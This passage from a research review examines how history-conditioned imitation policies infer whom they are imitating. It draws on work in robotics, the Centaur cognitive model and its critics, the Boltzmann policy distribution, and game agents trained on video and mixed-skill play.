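On-policy training can also leave a policy unable to infer whom it is imitating. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether the expert or the novice answers all the questions in it, and the answers never enter the history. The policy's own moves then give no evidence of who is answering, so its best prediction is an 11 percent chance of error on every move. If only the expert answers, the policy learns the expert's 2 percent instead. By this reasoning, a mixed group of teachers produces a policy that behaves like their average and resembles none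 of them, rather than the consistent individual that a single teacher would produce.

Neither method works with recorded data alone. Suppose a recording starts with the expert opening box 1, and the policy opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next or what the expert would then have advised. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because there the expert opened box 2 knowing it held the prize. More recordings don't help either, since none shows anyone finding a frog instead of the prize.

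*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. It explains that behavior cloning can match the expert when no unobserved factor influences both the expert's actions and their results, but is not guaranteed to otherwise. When such a factor exists, learning from recordings alone requires a further assumption about it.

### Inferring the hidden fact from its effects

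An expert may not be available to answer questions, so Vuorio and colleagues looked for a method that needs only recordings and access to the environment. They assume that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode and affects what happens after an action.

The researchers first let a policy explore the environment without access to the hidden fact. From these episodes, an inference network learns to compress the history so far into a short code that helps a second network predict the next state. Because the exploring policy's actions don't depend on the hidden fact, the inference network can learn about it only from how the environment responds. The researchers then run the inference network on the expert's recordings and train a policy to imitate the expert given the code. In a rollout, the agent alternates between updating the code and acting on it.

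In the bandit, this method closely matched the do(a) formula. The researchers also built three control tasks: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed, and an ant robot with a hidden destination. The method clearly outperformed behavior cloning in all three. It equaled DAgger in the first two and came close in the ant task, where the robot may set off in the wrong direction before it has enough information and an expert's advice on how to recover is especially useful.

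The researchers made the tasks' feedback noisy, which encourages a cloned policy to rely on the expert's actions instead. The results therefore show that the method can fix the problem where it is severe, but they don't show how often it is severe in practice.

They also prove that recordings alone can be enough if the expert takes every possible action in every state infinitely often within each episode, which is a strong assumption. Each recording then shows how the world responds even to actions the expert rarely chooses. The bandit meets this condition if episodes never end, because the expert pulls every arm at least 10 percent of the time. The box game does not meet it, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

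This method leaves out the demonstrator's identity too. A driver's personality doesn't change how the car responds to the brakes, so a code that only has to predict the car's response doesn't need to represent the driver's personality. With demonstrators of many types, a policy trained this way could still switch back and forth between them.

### Expecting one's own future play to be poor

Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem with goal conditioning, in which a model predicts what a demonstrator would do given that the episode ends well. People often use this method to get good play from a model trained on players of mixed skill.

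Their example is a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. A good player would always begin with a diamond.

Suppose the model learned from players who choose at random. One in four of those who begin with a diamond goes on to choose two more and win, while half of those who begin with a heart win. Two-thirds of the winners therefore began with a heart, so a model asked to play like a winner begins with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if the model began with a diamond, it would play the next two rounds perfectly, since every winner who began that way chose two more diamonds. Its preference for a heart reflects how poorly the people in the data played after choosing a diamond, rather than how well the model itself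 would play.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It makes an agent too cautious, because the agent avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. Unlike novice lock-in, it requires no mistake in the history, and a better predictor would have the same problem.

The fix is to let the model play, keep the episodes that end well, and retrain it on them. In the card game, the first round of retraining raises the chance of an opening diamond from one-third to one-half, because the model's own diamond openings always win. Further rounds raise it to two-thirds and then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the reward is all-or-nothing at the end, and the original model gives every action nonzero probability.

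A tic-tac-toe experiment tested retraining with a small model that had been trained on all 255,168 possible games and was then asked to play like a winner. Against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second, counting a draw as half a win. However, the model's measured incoherence did not fall consistently, so the experiment can't establish that removing incoherence caused the better play.

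Retraining a model on its own play can also correct self-delusion. In one padlock game, a player flips switches one at a time to match a 15-switch code. Ten of the switch settings are the same in every game, and the other five change. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so their last flip always opened the lock. A model trained on the recordings learned to predict that its own guesses would open the lock too. After it was retrained on its own games, with the failures correctly labeled, it stopped predicting success after wrong guesses. The gap between its predictions of success and the truth, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still had to guess the five changing switches, and it solved 17.1 percent of games, compared with 16.3 percent before.

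The accurate labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output enters its training data as ordinary text, retraining will only strengthen the model's delusions. Self-generated data helps in the padlock game because the lock itself determines whether each guess was right.

Robotics researchers use a similar cycle. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) starts with a history-conditioned policy and improves it on a new task through successive rounds of filtered behavior cloning. It also argues for broader initial data, because human operators mostly record competent, successful attempts, which omit much of what a robot might usefully try after a failure.

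### How robot policies use their past actions

Many robot policies receive only the present camera image and perhaps one recent one, because longer histories have often made them worse. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that policies with a longer history typically predicted the recorded actions more accurately but could do worse in rollouts. It suggests this may happen because a policy copies its previous action, which usually resembles the next one, or because a larger input is more likely to be unfamiliar.

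If a robot's main problem is copying its own past actions, each action should be unusually easy to predict from the ones before. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this on three simulated tasks in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous action alone, then compared its error on human demonstrations and on the policies' rollouts. Policies that output a single best guess were more predictable than the humans, as copying would suggest. Diffusion policies, a newer type that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, were about 10 to 100 times less predictable than the humans.

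Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies use their past actions too little. But their test measures only the robot's movements, so a robot that moved jerkily would get the same result even if its network used the past heavily.

One remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. This made its movements about as predictable as a human's. On four real tasks that require memory, such as counting scoops, policies trained this way succeeded 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 15 percent for policies without history. Policies with history but without the new training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. In some of the simulated tasks, demonstrators used different strategies, so a robot had to pick one and stick to it. A policy should then use its own past actions as evidence of which strategy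 it is following.

Later work casts doubt on this explanation. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained almost 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that long histories often worked well with enough data and a suitable network design. The design Torne and colleagues used did poorly. All the policies in the main comparison already reconstructed past actions, yet some still failed. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the earlier success came partly from freezing the network's image-processing component after training it on short histories, which Torne and colleagues had done only to save memory.

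When policies with long histories failed, it was usually because they handled objects clumsily, not because they forgot. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the center and later return it to its starting side, and the policies that completed the pushing usually chose the correct side. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that with little data, policies fit the recordings too closely and then cope badly with the situations their own actions create. They note that no one has rigorously established how far misleading correlations explain the failures of diffusion policies.

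Something like latching still occurs. In *BPP* (2026), a robot scooping marshmallows sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded, as if replaying a demonstration. Past-token prediction helped on two of the study's real-world tasks but did little on two others, including a search for a key in several drawers. A robot might pull away from a drawer because it found no key there or because it failed to grasp the handle, so its past movements don't show whether it has searched the drawer.

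The evidence on recent robot policies is therefore mixed, and it varies with the type of policy and the task. These results also provide little evidence about self-delusion, because in most of the tasks the robot's own cameras had recorded all the necessary information earlier in the episode, so the human operator had no private knowledge. To test for self-delusion, researchers could tell the operators which of two closed boxes holds an object, keep that information out of the recordings, and see whether the trained robot tries the other box after opening an empty one.

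## Whether simulated participants behave as consistent individuals

Psychology experiments mostly avoid the problem of private knowledge. A participant who must find out which of two slot machines pays better starts with only the instructions and learns the rest from rewards the experimenter records. A policy trained on the records has nearly the same evidence about the machines as the participant. The records mainly lack information about the participant's traits, such as how quickly they learn, how much they explore and how often they press a key without thinking.

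Centaur, a language model trained on records of this kind, is described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rewrote the data from 160 experiments as text, with each text containing the instructions and one participant's whole session, trial by trial. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices in gambling tasks, memory tests, category learning and other areas. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They froze its original weights and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the total.

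Centaur is trained by behavior cloning on tens of thousands of demonstrators, using a policy conditioned on history. Its training dataset, Psych-101, includes little information about individual differences, so Centaur has to infer what a participant is like mostly from their earlier choices, much as a language model infers an author from a text. The researchers hope to add participants' ages, personality traits and socioeconomic status.

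### Predicting a real person's next choice

In the main test, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not encountered in training. Before each prediction, it received everything the participant had done and seen so far. Its average log loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of 14 models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, while Llama gave it about 56 percent and the psychologists' models about 57 percent. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

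Some of Centaur's advantage over the psychologists' models may come from adapting to the individual, which the other models had no opportunity to do in this comparison. A participant's history shows both what they have learned so far and what kind of learner they are. The psychologists' models can use the first kind of information, because they update their estimate of each option after every reward. But while psychologists usually fit parameters such as the learning rate to each person separately, Binz and colleagues fitted one set to all the training participants together, so these models treated every new person as the same kind of learner.

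Binz and Schulz reported in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, a forerunner of the Centaur study, that the activations of a language model trained on human choices contained the information needed to capture differences between people. As with the skill probe in chess, this doesn't show that the model would use the information to act as one particular person.

### Letting the model make its own choices

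Psychologists call a rollout an open-loop simulation. Here, a program supplies the reward after each choice. A model that predicts the next choice well may still simulate participants poorly, because in the prediction test the real participant's choices keep correcting the model's estimate of what is happening.

A model can predict a person's next choice much better than chance and still simulate that person poorly. Suppose a person choosing between two slot machines repeats their previous choice on 90 percent of trials, and switches when their machine stops paying. A model that doesn't use rewards and always gives a repeat a probability of 90 percent has a log loss of about 0.33, less than half the 0.69 from random guessing. In an open-loop simulation, this model switches as often as the person does, but at random moments, so in the long run it chooses the better machine only half the time.

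A perfect predictor would not have this problem. If the transcript contained everything the participant knew, each of the predictor's runs would resemble one person, as in the expert-and-novice game. Bad simulations therefore suggest that the model predicts imperfectly, that the task differs from those in training, or that the transcript omits something the participants used. Transcripts may have such omissions because Binz and colleagues simplified some of the original instructions.

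Binz and colleagues ran Centaur open-loop on three tasks. One was the horizon task, in which a participant chooses between two slot machines and has either one free choice or six. Having six makes it worthwhile to try the less familiar machine first, because the participant can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur's average score was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and the standard deviations were almost identical (2.89 and 2.90). The averages were statistically equivalent to within 3 points, but this is a lenient standard because 3 points is slightly more than the standard deviation among the human scores. The matching standard deviations also don't show that the runs differed from one another as people do, since identical players would get different scores by luck. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur directed its exploration toward uncertain options about as much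 as people did.

Another task came from a study in which participants predicted how others would play four economic games. The others were either people or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the people correctly 64 percent of the time and the agent 35 percent of the time, and the original participants had also found the agent harder to predict. Centaur shares this weakness with humans as a group, but that has little bearing on whether a single run imitates the same person throughout.

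### The two-step task

The two-step task gives the best evidence about individuals. On each trial, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other spaceship's planet. The participant then makes a second choice on the planet they reach, which may yield treasure.

Suppose the left ship usually flies to the red planet, but this time it goes to the blue one, where the participant finds treasure. A model-free learner repeats whatever was followed by a reward, so they choose the left ship again. A model-based learner uses a mental model of how the task works. To return to the blue planet, they switch to the right ship, which usually goes there. The two kinds of learner tend to do the same thing after an ordinary flight, so the unusual flights reveal the difference.

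Binz and colleagues estimated how much each human session and each simulated run relied on model-based learning. Both sets of estimates peaked at mostly model-free and mostly model-based learning, with mixtures in between. They conclude that Centaur reproduces the distribution of behavior across the population, not just the behavior of the average participant.

Two peaks are also indirect evidence that individual runs are consistent. Suppose half the population is purely model-free and half purely model-based, and a session has 45 unusual flights. A policy that picked a new kind of learner at random after each unusual flight would act in a model-based way about half the time, and the share would fall between about 35 and 65 percent in 95 percent of runs. The estimates would form one peak in the middle, unlike the human estimates. Two peaks would appear only if most runs favored one kind of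 learning for much of the session.

This argument has some gaps. The estimate covers a whole run, so a run with an intermediate value might combine both kinds of learning throughout, as some people do, or start with one and end with the other. The fitting method could also exaggerate the peaks. If the parameter is a weight between 0 and 1, as it often is in models of this task, noisy estimates tend to pile up at the two ends even when the true value is in the middle. Fitting simulated learners who all have the same intermediate weight would show how much of the pattern comes from the method. Binz and colleagues also present the match with people only as a plot, without a numerical test of how close the two distributions are.

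### What a consistent individual would look like

A simulated participant should keep roughly the same parameters throughout a run. One could test this by estimating how model-based each run is, separately for its first and second halves, then checking whether the two estimates agree across runs. Real people get tired, learn and change strategy, so the two halves of a run should agree only about as well as the two halves of a human session do. The main Centaur study does not report a test like this.

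The runs should also differ from one another as much as people do. The two-step plot and the plot of exploration in the horizon task both address this. But realistic variation between runs isn't enough to establish consistency, because the overall scores could have a realistic spread even if many runs started behaving like a different person halfway through.

The most demanding requirement is that traits carry over between tasks. If people who take big risks in a gambling task also tend to explore more in a slot-machine task, simulated participants should show the same link when both tasks appear in one session. The link should be about as strong as it is in real people, where it may be weak. Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur can predict choices in tasks absent from its training data, but the history in those tests came from a real participant doing the new task, so Centaur never had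 to carry a person's traits from one task to another.

Whether consistency matters depends on how the simulated participants are used. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants for each experiment that an automated system designed, with about 96 trials per participant. It judged theories by how well they predicted the share of participants choosing each option. All participants saw the options in the same order regardless of their choices, so simulated participants that changed identity on every trial could in principle produce the same shares as consistent ones. A study of why some people learn differently from others would need consistent individuals.

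### Simulated participants who never switch

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to Centaur's simulations. It compares Centaur's next-choice predictions with its open-loop behavior on three tasks.

In a reversal task, one slot machine paid out on 80 percent of pulls and the other on 20 percent. After 50 trials, the two swapped without warning. Centaur predicted choices better than an instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size, but its own behavior changed less after the swap. On average, it shifted only weakly away from the first machine, with large differences between runs. Some runs chose the first machine every time after the first few trials, even after the swap. Others kept choosing each machine about half the time, as if at random.

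Namazova and colleagues generated the comparison data with a standard learning model that used the same parameters every time, so this result doesn't necessarily show a failure to simulate people. Real participants vary more, and some may press one key throughout or answer at random. A model that simply pursues rewards would resemble the artificial learner whether or not it resembled people, which might partly explain why Llama's behavior was closer.

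A run that never switches could be a form of lock-in. Suppose 5 percent of participants press the same key throughout, and the rest repeat their previous choice 90 percent of the time before the swap. The probability that a participant belongs to the first group is about 30 percent after 20 repeats in a row, and about 91 percent after 50. A policy that has repeated itself 50 times would therefore probably keep repeating. As in the two-player game, stuck runs would point to imperfect learning only if they made up more than 5 percent of all runs.

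Namazova and colleagues plotted only selected runs, so we can't tell how often runs get stuck. A better test would be to run Centaur on the exact task the human participants completed and compare the share of runs that never switch with the share of people who never switch. The swap may also have been harder for Centaur because the related experiment in Psych-101 had several reversals instead of one.

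Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the horizon task, and their result conflicts with the more favorable one from Binz and colleagues. People explored more when they had six free choices than when they had one, and then increasingly chose the better machine. Centaur's runs showed neither pattern clearly. Some of the disagreement may come from what the two studies measured. Binz and colleagues compared total scores and a fitted exploration parameter, whereas Namazova and colleagues compared how often the runs made the best choice at each point in a game. A simulated player can reach a realistic total score without improving over the game the way a person does.

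The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by color, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes from time to time. Centaur kept using a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and abandoned a rule after feedback that it was right, more often than people did. A stubborn participant would make many errors of the first kind but few of the second, so the excess of both suggests that Centaur responds too weakly to feedback. But these figures are averages over runs, so they could also come from a mixture of runs that switched rules too rarely and runs that switched too often. Reporting both error rates for each run would distinguish these possibilities.

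### Copying choices or modeling a person

Other critics argue that much of Centaur's advantage over psychologists' models comes from dependencies between one choice and the next, and has little to do with the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still outperformed those models on some tasks when they removed the task information, but did worse than those models on some other tasks when they removed the choice history.

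*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, tested Centaur with altered prompts on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. The researchers deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or when they were replaced, and on two tasks when only the choices remained. The researchers take this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

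The results with the false instructions are weaker evidence than they seem. Centaur is predicting what a participant did in this test, and the history shows that the participant often pressed other keys. Anyone predicting the next choice should conclude that this person is not following the instruction. The instruction would be much more informative in an open-loop simulation, where no human history contradicts it. If Centaur still ignored it on the first trial, that would be good evidence that it disregards instructions.

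Centaur does take the task into account to some extent. It predicted choices significantly better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions, on all four tasks. The Zhejiang researchers point out that this could be partly because the original text looks more like its training data.

In the main Centaur study, the model also predicted well in new settings, which partly answers the charge that it learned shortcuts. Psych-101 includes the two-step task with spaceships but not a version with magic carpets, and in that version Centaur's log loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the psychologists' model. No experiment in Psych-101 had used three slot machines, and in a task that did, Centaur's log loss was 0.42. The psychologists' model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 from random guessing. These results rule out simple memorization of particular experiments.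 But Centaur again received the real participants' choices, and a habit such as repeating the last choice can carry over to a new story or a third machine.

Any policy that infers whom it is imitating has to rely on the choice history, so this reliance is not a fault in itself. The question is whether Centaur copies a pattern or infers something about the person, such as that they learn slowly or pay little attention. The same question applies to the language models that continued their own wrong sums.

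An experiment could test whether Centaur infers a participant's traits or just copies their earlier choices by keeping those choices fixed and changing the recorded rewards. Repeating a choice ten times is sensible if it keeps being rewarded, but suggests a stubborn or inattentive person if it never is. If Centaur makes the same prediction after both histories, it is probably copying. An even better test would be whether it carries traits from one task to another, since the second task could use different keys and options, leaving no earlier pattern to copy.

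*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) questions whether good predictions reveal anything about how people think, since a system can match human behavior without sharing the mechanisms behind it. The researchers gave five general-purpose language models, none specially trained on Psych-101, a description of the two-step task and asked them to predict 300 human decisions. Their predictions were about as good as those reported for Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

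They couldn't always obtain the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each decision 150 times at a temperature of zero and counted the answers. This weakens their measurements, because such counts show little beyond which answer is most probable. Their argument also concerns mechanisms, and a simulated participant could behave consistently without thinking as a person does. The study tested next-choice prediction and did not run the models open-loop.

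*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when given simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. A run could then have stable parameters and still not resemble any person, for example if the model remembered far more than a person could.

### Sampling a whole policy

An alternative is to build consistency in from the start. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) starts from Boltzmann rationality, a common assumption that people are more likely to take sequences of actions that earn more reward. Under this assumption, a person's past actions don't help predict their next one once the current state is known. If someone takes the longer of two routes to work for four days, the model still gives the shorter route a higher probability on the fifth day.

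Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, according to

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where π is a policy, J(π) is the reward it earns on average, and β sets how strongly the distribution favors good policies. Each observed action then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. After four days on the longer route, policies that take it have gained weight, and the model predicts the longer route again.

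The space of policies is too large for exact calculation, so the researchers trained a network that turns a short list of random numbers into a policy. Each list stands for one possible person. In their more accurate prediction method, they generated thousands of episodes from these simulated people and trained a second network to predict the next action from the history. Like Centaur, this second network is a history-conditioned policy, but its demonstrators are artificial and each is consistent by design.

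The method was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. Within an episode of less than three minutes, it adapted to each player's habits and predicted their actions nearly as well as a behavior-cloned model trained on other people's games. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. The method needs no human games for training, but it must be given the players' goal, and it assumes that they are reasonably good at achieving it.

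To simulate a person, one would draw a single list of numbers and keep it for the whole episode. The run would then be consistent even if some of its actions happened to look like someone else's, because the policy would not have to infer its identity from those actions. Centaur has no such fixed identity, so its consistency depends on its past choices.

Whether simulated people differ from one another realistically is less certain. In Centaur the differences come from human data, whereas in Laidlaw and Dragan's method they depend on the reward and the researchers' assumptions. The researchers chose how predictable each simulated person would be in a given situation, using a value that made past actions more informative. They also computed a separate distribution for each of three kitchen layouts, so the numbers that describe a player in one kitchen don't describe the same player in another.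 Their test with real players measured how well the method predicted the next action, which doesn't show whether sampled policies would play as differently from one another as people do.

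## Game agents trained on video and on play of mixed skill

Online videos of people playing games are far more plentiful than recordings from psychology experiments, and they cover players of every level. But they usually show only the screen, whereas the computer in an experiment logs every key press. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover the missing actions and train policies on them.

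### Cloning Minecraft players from video

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent on videos of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to make tools and buildings. They first paid people to play while a program recorded the screen, keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action the player took at each moment of a video. This is much easier than predicting a player's next action, because the network also receives the frames that follow the action. The model correctly identified 90.6 percent of key presses and accounted for 97 percent of the variation in mouse movements in recordings it hadn't been trained on.

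The researchers then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "minecraft survival for noobs", which produced about 270,000 hours of video. They rejected videos whose descriptions mentioned consoles, multiplayer games and similar topics. Workers labeled 8,800 frames, and a classifier trained on those labels kept only stretches of the standard survival mode without logos or a picture of the player's face. About 70,000 hours remained. The inverse dynamics model labeled this video with actions, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict the actions by behavior cloning.

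None of these filters selected for skill. The search terms favor videos for beginners, but experts may well have made some of those videos, so the data probably mix strong and weak players in unknown proportions.

The resulting policy makes an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Most tools require a crafting table, and a proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make one. The policy's low rate could be because it imitates novices, because it imitates people who had already made a table before the video began, or because it predicts poorly.

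Further training on about 420 hours of paid players building a simple house raised the number of crafting tables the policy made 213-fold, and it began to make stone tools. The training could have taught new skills or shifted the policy toward a kind of player it could already imitate. Some of the ability seems to have been there already. Before this further training, the policy's play stopped improving a third of the way through training on web video, yet the longer the web training lasted, the better the policy played after the house-building data. The later web training had evidently taught it something that didn't show in its play at the time, although this may have been a better grasp of the images rather than a hidden ability to play well.

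### What six seconds can reveal about a player

VPT processes 128 frames at a time at 20 frames per second, which *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) gives as 6.4 seconds of history. The network can also use stored activations from earlier in the same video. It receives only frames, not its past actions, though the frames usually show what those actions were.

The 6.4-second window contains far fewer than 128 decisions. Cutting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a player can cut only about two logs in that time. In the expert-and-novice game, two correct moves raise the probability of "expert" from 50 percent to only 60, and it takes about 20 moves by an expert to reach 95 percent. If a Minecraft player makes one informative decision every three seconds, which is only a guess, 20 decisions take a minute, or more than nine windows.

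This estimate may be too pessimistic. Mouse movements carry information about skill even within a single decision, for example when a player fumbles in a menu. The screen also shows the player's health and some of the items they carry. A set of diamond tools usually takes a lot of play to acquire, so one frame that shows them can be better evidence of skill than the six seconds before it.

The same feature limits how completely a policy can forget. If an agent loses its tools through a mistake, it will still look like a player without tools long after the mistake has left the window.

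Baker and colleagues did not test whether VPT infers a player's skill or identity. Researchers could apply Karvonen's probe and skill vector to VPT, ranking the paid players by how quickly they made a particular tool.

The clearest sign of a feedback loop in VPT is how often the policy did nothing. People press no keys and don't move the mouse in 35 percent of frames, but early versions of the policy were often idle in more than 95 percent. A motionless screen suggests that the player has stepped away, so a few idle seconds can lead the policy to predict more idleness. A perfect predictor would be idle only as often as people are, so the excess must come from imperfect learning. Feedback can't explain all of the excess, since one version that predicted each key separately was often idle even after the researchers had removed every idle frame from its training data.

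They also tried telling the policy what the player intended. About 17,000 hours of the video had closed captions, in which players sometimes say what they are about to do. After training on this captioned video, a smaller version of the policy traveled further when given the text "I'm going to explore" and collected more seeds when told to collect seeds. But when told to make a wooden pickaxe while it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. The researchers think it was following what players usually craft next. What is on the screen can therefore outweigh a stated intention, and it might also outweigh a stated level of skill.

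### Newer agents and shorter histories

More recent video-trained agents tend to use less of the past. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a range of 3D games on recordings of paid players and public videos with inferred actions. When the network was given its past actions, it predicted recordings well but played poorly. They attribute this to the network copying those actions, since players often hold a key down for many frames. This copying is a form of latching, and play improved once they hid the past actions.

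In the racing game *Need for Speed*, players put the car into gear at some point during the countdown. If a policy's earlier actions are hidden from it, it can't learn that players become more likely to shift the longer they have waited.

Yue and colleagues watched their policy play and judged it to be at about the level of a human novice. The policy could be imitating novices or imitating better players badly, and their experiments don't distinguish the two. They also didn't test whether the policy keeps one style through an episode. They plan to give it a longer history, which more complex games will require.

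*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used a different source of actions: videos in which players overlay a picture of a gamepad that lights up the buttons they press. A network can recognize the lit buttons. The dataset contains 40,000 hours of such videos from 818 creators and more than 1,000 games. The overlays began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and later spread to casual players. The dataset deliberately includes both groups.

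NitroGen receives a single frame and outputs the next 16 actions together. The researchers found no benefit from adding more past frames, even when they spaced the frames further apart. They suggest that the opening situation in an action game already shows what to do. Producing 16 actions at once made the agent's behavior more consistent than producing them one at a time, but each new set of 16 depends only on a new frame, so any consistency over a whole episode must come from what is on the screen. The main evaluation measures how often the agent completes tasks that typically last a few minutes at most. Earlier frames might still help an agent keep one style of play, even if they don't help it complete these tasks.

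The players in these videos also use different controller settings. One may jump with a button that another uses to attack, and the same push of a joystick may turn the view by different amounts. A longer history could help a policy infer the settings from the effects of its actions, such as how far the view turned. But it would be self-delusion for the policy to treat its own choice of a button as evidence of what the button does.

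Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that policies trained on demonstrations inherit the demonstrators' uneven skill. Some of the newest agents they cover use imitation only as a first stage. One, Gamer, learned from about 2,400 hours of gameplay, then from about 1,000 hours of annotated play, and finally by reinforcement learning. On two side quests excluded from training, its milestone success rates rose from 34.4 and 47.9 percent after the first stage to 80.0 and 83.6 percent at the end. Rewards can push an agent toward good play whatever mixture of players it first imitated, but they do not encourage it to keep to one person's style unless style affects the reward.

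### Recognizing a player from a short trace

In chess, one game gives only a rough estimate of a player's rating. Style may be easier to recognize. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas, 2025) tests how much of a player's style shows in a short stretch of raw actions. MicroRTS is a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and attack. The researchers recorded matches between 13 programs, with no human players.

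The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence into a short vector and reconstructs the sequence from it. They did not give the network the programs' names. Each sequence had 32 steps, counting only steps at which the player issued a command. The researchers took the openings of matches played on the same map and from the same side, grouped the openings' vectors into 13 clusters, and compared the clusters with the programs that had played.

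On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the agreement for vectors computed from actions alone averaged 0.66 over the 11 maps used in training and was 0.67 on a new map. Eighteen simple statistics about each sequence, mostly how often a program used each kind of command, reached 0.60 and 0.62. A few dozen commands can therefore carry a lot of information about which program is playing, much of it in plain counts.

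Some of the mismatches make sense. The clustering merged MixedBot with Tiamat, one of the programs MixedBot is built from. Openings by Mayari, one of the strongest programs, mostly formed their own group, but a few ended up among programs that play at random. In those matches, one of Mayari's workers had blocked another's path, and the blocked worker moved back and forth. Mayari recovered only after the 32 steps were over.

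A policy that imitated all 13 programs and remembered 32 steps could misjudge itself in the same way. After a few confused moves, its history would resemble random play, and it might continue to move randomly. Mayari recovered because its strategy didn't depend on inferring who was playing.

People would probably be harder to tell apart than these programs, some of which follow entirely different strategies. One program does nothing, and the clustering grouped it with programs that had crashed.

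### How much a policy should remember

A policy with a short memory can recover from mistakes once they drop out of that memory, but it also loses evidence of whom it has been imitating. Suppose that in the expert-and-novice game the policy uses only the most recent moves and, as before, starts from even odds between the two players. The table shows how often one player's recent moves would fit the other player better, and how quickly this changes with the length of the memory.

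| Moves remembered | Expert's moves look like the novice's | Novice's moves look like the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 32.8% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

When a stretch of moves in a rollout misleads the policy about whom it is imitating, the policy begins to play more like the other player, and these new moves then fill its memory. A policy that remembers five moves switches this way all the time. An error drops out of its memory after five more moves, but so does everything else it has done, so no rollout resembles one person for long. With a memory of 100 moves, most rollouts resemble one person throughout, and a rollout that has settled on the novice will probably stay there for a very long time.

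For a perfect predictor, the length of memory changes only how evenly the errors are spread across rollouts. The average error rate stays at 11 percent whatever the length.

Memory does raise the average error rate if the policy can't quite match the expert. Suppose the policy errs on 5 percent of moves when it plays as the expert. With no memory, it errs on 12.5 percent of moves overall. With a full memory, about 28 percent of rollouts settle on the expert and the rest on the novice, so the average is 15.8 percent. If it errs on 10 percent of moves as the expert, the average is 15 percent with no memory and, in the long run, 20 percent with a full one.

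So forgetting keeps an imperfect imitator's past mistakes from affecting its later play. This may be part of why a shorter context kept a language model accurate for longer in the running-sum task. But a policy without memory never produces a long stretch of expert play. At an expert-play error rate of 5 percent, someone who can run many rollouts and keep the best would still prefer full memory, because more than a quarter of rollouts end with the policy playing as the expert. At 10 percent, only short rollouts would end that way.

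A designer can avoid some of this trade-off by separately storing the identity of the person being imitated, as with the style codes for simulated drivers. The policy could then discard its record of recent mistakes without losing that identity.

### Tilting the prediction toward a high score

Another way to use data of mixed skill is to let the model estimate how well the game will go, then push that estimate upward. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) did this for 41 Atari games. The training data include no human play and come from DQN agents, programs that learned the games by reinforcement learning. They cover 50 stages in each of two training runs per game, from beginner to expert. The researchers kept all the weak play, arguing that it is more varied than expert play and may teach a model what follows from bad decisions.

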